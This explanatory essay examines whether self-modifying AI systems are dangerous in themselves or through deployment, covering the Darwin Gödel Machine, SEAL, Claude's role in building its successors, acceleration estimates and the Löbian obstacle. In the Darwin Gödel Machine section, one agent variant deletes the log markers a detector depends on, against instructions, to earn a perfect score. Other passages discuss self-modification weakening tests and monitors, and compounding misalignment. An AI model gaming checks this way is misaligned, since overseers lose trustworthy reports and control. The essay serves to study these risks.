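# Are self-modifying AI systems dangerous in themselves, or only through how they are deployed and overseen?

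## What self-modification, self-reference and danger mean

A self-modifying AI system is one that can change the notes it keeps, the tools it uses, the program that runs it, or the numbers that determine its behaviour. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" that might follow once machines could design more capable successors. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. It still needed its user to discard the unproductive rules, as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*.

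Most current work concerns agents, AI models that act through tools over many steps to complete a task. Ren and colleagues describe an agent as a trained model, whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, combined with a scaffold, the ordinary program that gives the model instructions, memory and tools. An agent can help change either part.

People disagree about whether self-modification in AI systems is dangerous in itself, or only because of where a system runs, what instructions it has and who checks its work. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some arises because writers use "self-modification" and "danger" in several ways.

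### Self-reference

Self-reference is a system's ability to take its own code, instructions or reasoning as an object that it reads and reasons about. The smallest example is a program that prints its own text, which programmers call a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. One line of Python is enough:

    s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)

The first half stores a template, a copy of the program with a gap (the `%r`) where the template itself should go. The second half fills the gap with the template and prints the result, which matches the program character for character. Simple quotation would not work. Hadzilacos (2025) points out in *Recursion Theorem*, a set of University of Toronto lecture notes, that a program that stores some text and prints it has not printed itself, because the program also includes the instruction to print.

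A program can also use its own code. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem, which guarantees that for any computable procedure that takes a program's code as an input, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own code. In symbols, for every computable t(code, x) there is a program R whose output on each input x is t(⟨R⟩, x), where ⟨R⟩ is the code of R. Hadzilacos explains this as an imaginary instruction, GetSelf, that gives a program its own code. His first example computes factorials. For any input x above zero, the program fetches its code, runs it on x − 1 and multiplies the answer by x.

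Running these programs changes nothing in the world. The quine prints the same line every time and leaves its own file unchanged. The factorial program produces a number.

Self-reference does cause problems in logic. Suppose a program D could decide, for every program and every input, whether the program accepts the input. Then one could write a program that fetches its own code, runs D on it and does the opposite of what D predicts. D would be wrong about that program, so no such D exists. Hadzilacos uses the same device to prove Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can settle, for every program, a non-trivial question about which inputs it accepts. Löb's theorem, a related result, limits what a system can prove about its own proofs. Rice's theorem is a mild warning to anyone who hopes to certify a rewritten program just by reading it. It rules out a method that works on every program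 but leaves open whether a reviewer can check a particular one.

An agent that acts in the world can put a description of itself to practical use. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to a formal theory of such agents, observes that traditional models place the agent outside its environment, whereas a real agent is a physical system whose parts can be modified. An agent with an accurate description of its parts and some way to change them can use the description to guide the changes. An agent can also change itself without such a description. For example, an agent that saves a note after each task alters its later behaviour without reading its own code.

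### What a system can change

Self-modification is a change that a system chooses or produces in its own memory, tools, code, weights or goals. These are listed roughly from shallow to deep. The resulting version, or new system, is the system's successor.

| Level | What changes | A simple case |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes and records that the agent reads in later tasks | The agent saves a criticism of its last attempt |
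| Tools | Functions that the agent can call | The agent writes a new function and stores it |
| Scaffold | Instructions and control logic | The agent edits the program that runs it |
| Weights | The numbers inside the model | The model writes data for its own further training |
| Goals | What the system aims at | The system rewrites its statement of purpose |
| Successor | The whole system | The system helps to build the model that replaces it |

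The borders between scaffold, memory and tools are partly a matter of convention. Ren and colleagues count memory and tools as parts of the scaffold. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, separate memory from tools by form. They class text that influences the model's reasoning as memory, and executable code that extends what the agent can do as tools. Under this definition, a written example of how to call a calculator is memory, and the calculator is a tool.

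Both surveys require the change to last, so a plan that an agent drafts during a task and discards at the end does not count. Lin and colleagues also require that some measure of success guide the change, which excludes an agent that just adds every conversation to a log.

Deeper changes tend to be harder to reverse. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as faster and easier to undo than weight changes. A developer who kept a copy of the old weights can restore them, so Lin and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that nobody can precisely roll back a change to weights. The hard part is removing one lesson while keeping the others. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, adds that auditors can follow a change more easily when it happens outside the weights.

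AI systems have no separate component that holds their goals. If a goal is in written instructions, editing the scaffold changes it. If it is implicit in the weights, further training may change it without anyone being able to locate the change. "Goal" can also refer to the tasks an agent practises on, as it does in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026). Setting itself harder practice problems does not by itself change an agent's purpose.

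Recursive self-improvement is self-modification that makes a system better at making the next improvement, including by building a successor. Much self-modification doesn't do this. For example, a saved note about a website's layout helps an agent the next time it visits that site, but doesn't make the agent better at improving itself.

### Who chooses the change

Every modern AI model changes a great deal before anyone uses it. Engineers usually train a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its weights to reduce a measured error. Most of the surveys don't count this as self-modification, though the point is disputed. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) distinguish self-evolving agents by the "locus of autonomy". Human engineers curate the data and schedule the updates in a traditional pipeline, while a self-evolving agent initiates its own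 learning. Lin and colleagues accordingly leave out InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned with human feedback, and include "self-rewarding" language models, which generate and score their own training examples.

The extent to which a system modifies itself is a poor guide to how much it can do. An ordinary neural network's weights stay fixed once training ends. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) describes a small experimental network whose weights keep changing while it works. For each input, the weight matrix produces an answer and specifies which of its own entries to change, towards what value and how strongly. The network applies that change before the next input. Gradient descent sets only the starting values. The researchers then switched the task partway through, from recognising handwritten characters to classifying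 photographs. The network reached 53.3% accuracy on the photographs, against 50.4% for a comparison network in which the weights that generate the updates stayed fixed. Although the network modified all of itself at every step, it only classified images.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A model attempts tasks, an outside program scores the attempts, and gradient descent strengthens whatever scored well. Engineers supply everything except the data, which comes from the model's own behaviour. Jiang would call this a "fixed loop", because an agent must provide the tasks, the feedback or the update rule to qualify as self-evolving, and here it provides none of them. Ren and colleagues recognise an indirect mode of self-improvement, in which an agent's experience feeds an external training procedure, and that seems to include reinforcement learning. This is hard to reconcile with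 their remark that standard machine learning falls short of true self-improvement because it adjusts parameters within a fixed architecture. A system called SEAL is closer to self-modification. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes how SEAL trains a model to write its own training data, so that the model's output drives a lasting change to its weights. The paper also reports that performance on earlier tasks declined as these self-edits accumulated.

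If self-modification means a change that the system chooses or produces, ordinary training falls outside it, SEAL falls inside, and reinforcement learning falls somewhere between. A wider definition could include ordinary training, since nobody approves the individual steps of gradient descent, and a harmful change does the same harm whether it came from outside the system or inside. But engineers who choose the data and the timing can stop, test the new version and compare it with the old one before using it, while a system that makes those choices for itself may skip these checks. Gao and colleagues treat self-modification as a matter of degree, from "proto-evolution" to fully autonomous "strong self-evolution", which they say is still an aspiration.

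### Hazard, risk and placement

Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, whatever its surroundings. Risk is the likelihood and severity of that harm, given the hazard and what it can reach. *Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Authority (HSA), gives the example of water on the floor of a room, which is a slipping hazard to anyone who walks through. If a barrier is put across the door, the hazard remains but the risk becomes minimal.

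The Open University summarizes risk as Risk = Hazard × Exposure. The formula isn't literal arithmetic, but it shows that there is no risk without exposure, however severe the hazard. For an AI system, exposure depends largely on placement, meaning where the system runs and what data, networks, money or machines it can reach. An agent that rewrites its own tools creates less exposure on an isolated machine full of practice problems than it does with access to a company's payments.

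Traditional safety engineering focuses on how and where a system will be used. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. Some standards let engineers assess a component without knowing its use, but McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult in practice. For example, an electric motor for a car might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and analysing every possible use is more complex than analysing one actual design.

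HSA also ranks the ways of controlling a hazard, and the ranking applies fairly well to AI. The best control is to eliminate the hazard, which here would mean building no self-modifying systems. The second is to substitute something less harmful, such as an agent that can edit its notes but not its weights. The third is to isolate the hazard, for instance by running a model's actions in a sandbox, an isolated software environment. Procedures, such as a rule that a person must approve each update, rank lower. Such an approval is one kind of check, a term that covers any test, monitor or human decision that can stop an action or reject an update.

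The wet floor analogy is weak in one respect, because water cannot move the barrier but a system that can change its own permissions might. Exposure would then no longer be independent of the hazard.

### Three meanings of "dangerous in itself"

Taken literally, "dangerous in themselves" means that self-modifying systems do harm wherever they are deployed. Hardly anyone defends that claim. McDermid and colleagues reject this way of thinking because, on the engineering view, nobody can assess benefit or risk outside an application. They note that a model able to acquire resources and run extra copies of itself could be benign, for example if it only produced pictures of cats. AI developers' safety frameworks do focus on capabilities apart from any particular use, but even they tend to treat the risk as conditional. The Google DeepMind framework that McDermid and colleagues discuss sets thresholds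 at which a model may pose heightened risk "without additional mitigation". Those who come closest to the literal claim think a sufficiently capable system would escape any setting, so the setting would offer no protection.

A more modest claim is that an agent allowed to modify itself carries more risk than an otherwise identical copy that is not, running on the same machine with the same permissions. Security researchers tend to agree. Lin and colleagues argue that in a fixed agent, a malicious instruction lasts until someone resets the session, but a self-modifying agent may save it to memory or build it into a tool, where it survives the reset. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that information that was legitimate in one role can gain more authority in a later one, so reusing it can become unsafe even if its content hasn't changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)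 rates retrieving an existing skill as low risk, writing new skills as medium, an agent's edits to its own instructions as high, and changes to weights or architecture as very high. These ratings are judgements, given without measurements.

Doubters reply that most bad changes only make a system worse at its job, and that its operators can detect this by testing a copy and then reverse the change. A fixed system also carries risk. Irie and colleagues point out that many environments keep changing after training stops, so people may need to retrain a network that cannot adapt.

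The third claim is that self-modification might weaken the tests, monitors and approvals around a system, which anyone who trusts the system because of its placement is relying on. The comparative claim can be true even when this one is false, since an agent may save a bad lesson while every check around it works as designed. But *Ouroboros* (2026), which describes a coding agent that develops its own core program, acknowledges that the process that improves performance can also weaken the controls on later actions, including tests and review rules. Lin and colleagues argue that any safety mechanism inside the part a system can redesign becomes one more thing for it to optimise. Self-modification also makes certification harder, even if nothing tampers with a check. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, robot-safety standards assume that a machine's behaviour is fixed before deployment,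 and they give no clear way to recertify a machine that keeps changing.

Designers of self-modifying agents mostly accept that self-modification can be dangerous but deny that the danger is inherent in the ability. *Ouroboros* lets the agent alter its own recovery routines, but a supervisor outside the agent's control keeps the power to halt it, replace it or roll it back. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, freezes the underlying model and lets the agent modify only a small add-on and a versioned scaffold. Each change must pass a statistical gate that issues an auditable certificate, and all the changes share a fixed allowance for error. On 52 software-repair problems, the full set of mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one strong model and from 29 to 34 with another. Sengupta acknowledges that the gates can only select among behaviours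 that the frozen model already produces.

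## How present AI systems change themselves

Sengupta's agent needs a statistical certificate for every change. Many self-modifying systems use a simpler method. They make a change, test the result on a set of problems, and keep it if it scores well. The protection this gives depends on who supplies the test, who approves the new version, and where the process runs. These conditions are quite different for a program that edits its own scaffold, a model that writes its own training data, and a company whose AI model writes most of its code.

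### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. They named it after the Gödel machine, a 2003 proposal for a program that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. They consider such proofs impossible in practice, so their system tests each change instead.

The first agent was deliberately simple. It was a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The model's weights stayed fixed, but the agent could edit the Python code that held its instructions, tools and working methods. Each round has four steps:

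1. A fixed outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the test problems and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The outer program tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

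The score comes from SWE-bench, a public benchmark. Each problem gives the agent a real software project and a bug report, and a solution has to pass the project's own tests. Because testing is expensive, a new agent first attempts 10 problems, then 50 more if it can still edit code. Only agents that solve over 40% of these 60 problems and rank in the archive's top two go on to a set of 200.

No person approves the variants, and a low score alone doesn't exclude one. Keeping low-scoring variants turned out to be useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents before a later change produced a new record.

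Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of SWE-bench problems the agent solved rose from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ordinary software engineering. For example, the agent gained a tool that could replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. It also began to try each problem several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

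An agent can get better at fixing bugs without getting better at improving agents, so these scores alone don't establish recursive self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues assume that the two skills go together, because editing an agent is a coding task. Better evidence comes from comparing the full system with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version's gains tapered off quickly, while the full system kept improving for longer, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements.

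The new scaffold also worked with models that weren't used to develop it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19% of the problems and the best evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23% and 33%. So a safety test of a scaffold with one model may be a poor guide to what it can do with another.

The agents ran in sandboxes with strict time limits and limited network access, and the researchers never used them for real software development. The archive preserved every change for later inspection. The agents also couldn't alter the program that chose parents and maintained the archive.

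However, one variant did tamper with a means of detecting errors. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same process to reduce a fault in which a model reports using a tool that it never ran. Their detector relied on markers in the agent's logs that indicated tool use. The variant removed the code that logged these markers, despite instructions not to, and received a perfect score without fixing the fault. The researchers discovered this when they inspected its code.

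This is reward hacking, obtaining a high score by means the designers did not intend. It did no harm outside the experiment, and it doesn't contradict the researchers' statement that they found no malicious behaviour, because a process that keeps whatever scores well can find a way around a detector without any intent to deceive. But the detector depended on code the agent could edit, which is the weakness Lin and colleagues warn about. Zhang and colleagues suggest making part of the system unmodifiable so that this part can evaluate and halt the rest.

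Some newer systems leave less of the process fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on automated algorithm design, reports that *Hyperagents* (2026) and the earlier Gödel Agent also make the procedure for modifying the agent editable. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. This leaves less opportunity to test a new version before it acts. They also describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which keeps the archive but chooses parents by estimating how productive an agent's whole line of descendants will be. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses them mainly by the agent's own score.

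### SEAL

SEAL trains a model to write its own training data. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it changes the model's weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) calls the material that the model writes for its own update a "self-edit". In the paper's main experiment, the self-edit is a list of statements that follow from a short passage of text.

The system has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a self-edit. A separate program trains the model further on this material, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In symbols, the update is

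    θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

where θ stands for the current weights, SE for the self-edit, SFT for supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples) and θ′ for the new weights.

The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. For each passage, the model writes five, and the program tries each one separately. The program rewards the self-edit that produces the updated model with the most correct answers, and trains the original model to write more like it. The method is slow because the program has to train and test a model to score each self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

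A self-edit that helps a model with its current weights may not help once those weights change, so Zweiger and colleagues score each self-edit only with the current version of the model. A person's approval of a self-edit could likewise go out of date after the next update.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, with passages from a standard reading-comprehension dataset:

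| Training before the questions | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, after the outer loop | 47.0% |

The small model had learned to write training material that suited it about as well as material from GPT-4.1, a much larger and stronger model. When the researchers trained the small model on 200 passages together, its score was lower, at 43.8%, but the lead of its own material over GPT-4.1's was larger.

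A second experiment used grid puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. The model chose its self-edit from a set of options. It could rotate or flip the example grids to make more training data, and could set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The outer loop raised the success rate from 20% to 72.5%, while a configuration designed by people solved every puzzle. This is weaker evidence because there were only eight test puzzles, which the researchers had selected as solvable for this model.

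In both experiments, the questions and correct answers came from outside the model. Zweiger and colleagues criticise earlier methods in which a model generates its own reward, because these are limited by how well the model can judge. But they suggest that a model could write its own test questions, so that SEAL could be used on text that comes without any. A model that wrote both the lesson and the test might score well by setting easy questions, or by repeating the same mistake in both.

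No person reviews the self-edits. The reward also doesn't measure whether the model retains what it already knew, which helps explain why SEAL gets worse at earlier tasks. Zweiger and colleagues propose a penalty for this decline.

The model's control over its own training is narrow. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that specifies how a system changes. In SEAL and in the follow-up's own experiments, a self-edit can only supply training data and settings to a fixed update method. An operator could therefore stop the process before the update.

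### An AI model that helps to build its successor

At an AI company, the loop can include the whole process of developing a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) describes how the company uses its model Claude to develop later versions. This changes the software for building and running the models, and eventually the next model, but doesn't require any running copy of Claude to alter itself.

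A typical cycle starts when a person sets a goal, such as finding out why a training job keeps crashing. Claude works out a method, writes the code and runs it. Before a change enters the company's codebase, an automated Claude reviewer checks it for bugs and security flaws. Engineers direct and review the work. Better software and faster experiments help produce the next model, which can take on more of the work.

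Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

The source of the score depends on the task. In one recurring test, people chose a clear score in advance, which is how much faster Claude can make a small training program run while still passing fixed correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. However, the starting code has far more room for improvement than a real training run.

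The scoring is less independent when the task is to judge what to do next. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and had Claude models propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the proposals with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model's proposal higher 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' proposals higher only about 20% of the time.

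Claude has also carried out a research project with little help. The project studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

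As Claude produces more code, human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic explains this by Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

    1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If writing code takes 80% of a project's time, making it instantaneous would make the project at most five times as fast, because review and other human work would still take the other 20%.

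This creates pressure to hand more of the review to Claude. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is useful because the company's engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them. It may also share some of the author's blind spots if both are built on the same kind of model.

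Anthropic warns that if models come to build their successors entirely, the rare cases of misalignment in today's models could compound. Misalignment means behaviour or aims that the developers did not intend. A model with a slight fault might pass it on through the training data it writes or the tests it designs, and its successor might do the same. The faults could become more frequent and harder to understand until people lost control. Anthropic also describes a more hopeful future in which well-aligned models solve problems that people have not, or stop development themselves. It presents both futures as possible and has no measurements that favour either. It says full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

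In this loop, Claude works inside the company's live systems, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine worked on test problems in a sandbox. In one case, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster where tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, and it found and fixed the cause in about two hours. A mistake made with that access could also have done much more damage than one made in a sandbox.

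### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Some observers see AI's part in its own development as the beginning of fully automated research, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing tools, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. One way to find out who is right is to measure whether the models are improving faster than before.

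METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index of scores on many benchmarks, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

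The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The cause is harder to establish than the pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors contributed more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

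METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This need not conflict with Anthropic's account of human review as a bottleneck, because review slows development only while a company keeps it in place, and the company can review less or leave more of the review to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

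If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, treats progress as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add together. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast as before for the total growth rate to double, and Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3 times.

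Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of labour. Making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast would then require 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to about 10 times, because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate a gain of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's result. But people often overestimate how much AI helps them, as Anthropic acknowledges. Cotra's result is also sensitive to her assumption that labour counts for half of the process. If it counted for two thirds, an increase of about 3 to 5 times would be enough before the final adjustment.

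In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but found no significant end-to-end acceleration. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality and speed of the company's recent releases. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems at the company help design models, generate training data and debug their successors. Kavukcuoglu said that people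 would continue to oversee the process.

These statements may be consistent. AI can do a lot of the work on a new model without speeding up the whole process if the slowest steps still depend on people or computing power. The companies may also differ, and they measured progress differently. The evidence for a large acceleration is therefore strongest at Anthropic, where much of it remains secret.

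People can still intervene at some point in all three loops, although no one has to approve each change in the Darwin Gödel Machine or SEAL.

| Loop | What changes | Who scores and approves the change | Where it runs | Where a person could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | A public benchmark supplies the score, and a fixed program admits working variants to the archive | Sandboxes with limited network access | Between rounds, or before anyone uses a variant outside the sandbox |
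| SEAL | The model's weights | Outside questions supply the score, and a training program applies the updates | A research training set-up | Before the program applies a self-edit, or afterwards by restoring the old weights |
| Claude at Anthropic | The company's code and the next model | Tests, Claude judges and people score the work, and automated and human reviewers check the code | The company's live systems | When setting the goal, reviewing the code, starting a training run or releasing the model |

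## Whether a system can prove its own changes safe

Tests like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine cover only the cases that somebody included. The original Gödel machine was designed to rely instead on proof, which can cover every case. Logic limits this approach, because a system that reasons by proof cannot, in general, prove that its own proofs are reliable.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be a poor one, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher looks for a better program and a proof that switching to it is worthwhile.

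"Worthwhile" is defined by a utility function, a formula that gives a number to how well things go for the machine. In the main example, it is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

    u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's state, Env is the state of its surroundings, r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value.

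The proof searcher reasons from axioms, statements that it accepts without proof. They describe the hardware, the initial program, the sources of reward, the utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. The searcher can add a line to a proof only by applying fixed rules, so it cannot produce an invalid proof. It searches until it proves a "target theorem" of this form:

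    u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the current program)

The machine then runs the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that any such switch is "globally optimal", provided that no contradiction follows from the axioms. A switch is globally optimal if switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find something else. Keeping the current program includes continuing to search, so its utility already reflects every better program that the searcher might find later. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false.

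However, this argument requires the axioms to be true as well as consistent. Consistent axioms can still describe the hardware or the environment wrongly, and then a valid proof can have a false conclusion.

The result depends just as heavily on the utility function. Schmidhuber allows any function that someone can write as a formula, and a change that is optimal for a badly chosen function may be terrible for people. The machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement is provably better according to the old one, which tends to preserve the original goal, whether or not it was good. The machine might also delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, if the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible.

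The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine therefore has to ignore some changes that would improve it, because it cannot prove that they would. Schmidhuber expected that many useful changes would be easy to prove useful. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is almost certainly worth the small effort of making the change, whatever the exact utilities are.

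### Löb's theorem

The main difficulty comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that includes basic arithmetic. "T ⊢ P" means that T proves the statement P. "□P" is the statement "T proves P", which T can express by representing proofs as numbers. Löb's theorem is:

    If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

In words, if T proves that "if P is provable in T, then P is true", then T also proves P itself. T can therefore prove □P → P only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because □P → P looks harmless. It means only that T does not prove P if P is false.

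The proof uses self-reference in much the same way as a quine. For any P, one can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P":

    S ↔ (□S → P)

Now assume that T ⊢ (□P → P).

1. If T proves S, it also proves □S → P, which is equivalent to S. It also proves □S, because checking a proof is mechanical and T can describe the check. So T proves P. T can carry out this whole argument itself, which gives T ⊢ (□S → □P).
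2. Combining this with the assumption gives T ⊢ (□S → P).
3. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so T ⊢ S.
4. T can verify its proof of S, so T ⊢ □S. With step 2, this gives T ⊢ P.

Let P be the false statement "0 = 1". If T proves "if 0 = 1 is provable in T, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem T proves that 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent. Since T can prove that 0 ≠ 1, the conditional is equivalent to "T never proves that 0 = 1". This means that T is consistent, because in standard logic an inconsistent theory proves every statement. So a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

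Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers two copies of a program that can read each other's code. Each cooperates only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will, so each one's choice depends on the result of the other's search. Their code guarantees that if a short proof of cooperation exists, they cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that such a proof does exist if the length limit is high enough, so both programs find it and cooperate. No contradiction follows, because the code guarantees only for this one statement that if it has a short proof, it is true. A program that assumed the same for every statement would be assuming it for false ones too.

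### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that a self-modifying agent seems to need this general assumption. They called the problem the Löbian obstacle. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works through it with a simple agent.

The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof in T that it is at least as good as the default. If the proof is valid, the agent follows the suggestion, and otherwise it takes the default action. Anyone who thinks that T proves only true statements can see that this agent will do at least as well as its default.

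Now suppose the suggestion is to replace the agent with a successor that has the same design but is better at finding suggestions. The parent cannot work out everything the successor will do, so it needs a general argument:

1. The successor will depart from its default only if it has a proof in T that the new action is at least as good.
2. Whatever the successor proves in T is true.
3. Therefore, the successor will do at least as well as its default.

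The parent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step is □P → P (if T proves P, then P is true), where P can be "this action is at least as good as the default" for any action. If T proved the second step for every action, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every action is at least as good as the default. So the parent cannot justify the second step in T if T is consistent and some actions are worse than the default.

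The parent can still check a particular proof and accept its conclusion, but it can't approve in advance all the proofs its successor might later find.

One way to make the argument work is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the successor uses T₀ and cannot use this argument to approve another. Each generation can prove less than its parent, even if it is faster or more capable in other ways.

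This happens even when nothing is wrong with the successors. Mathematicians who accept one further, fairly standard axiom can show that all these theories are consistent, so the agent is refusing changes that an outsider can see are safe.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle, because a Gödel machine cannot prove that a replacement using the same theory is consistent. It also has trouble evaluating the option of staying as it is. The machine can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, in which case it could "prove" that any program was an improvement and might happen to adopt the best one possible. It therefore can't prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than no rewrite. If this is right, even Schmidhuber's faster subroutine could be hard to approve. His optimality theorem would still hold, but it might apply to very few changes, since it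 covers only those the machine can prove worthwhile.

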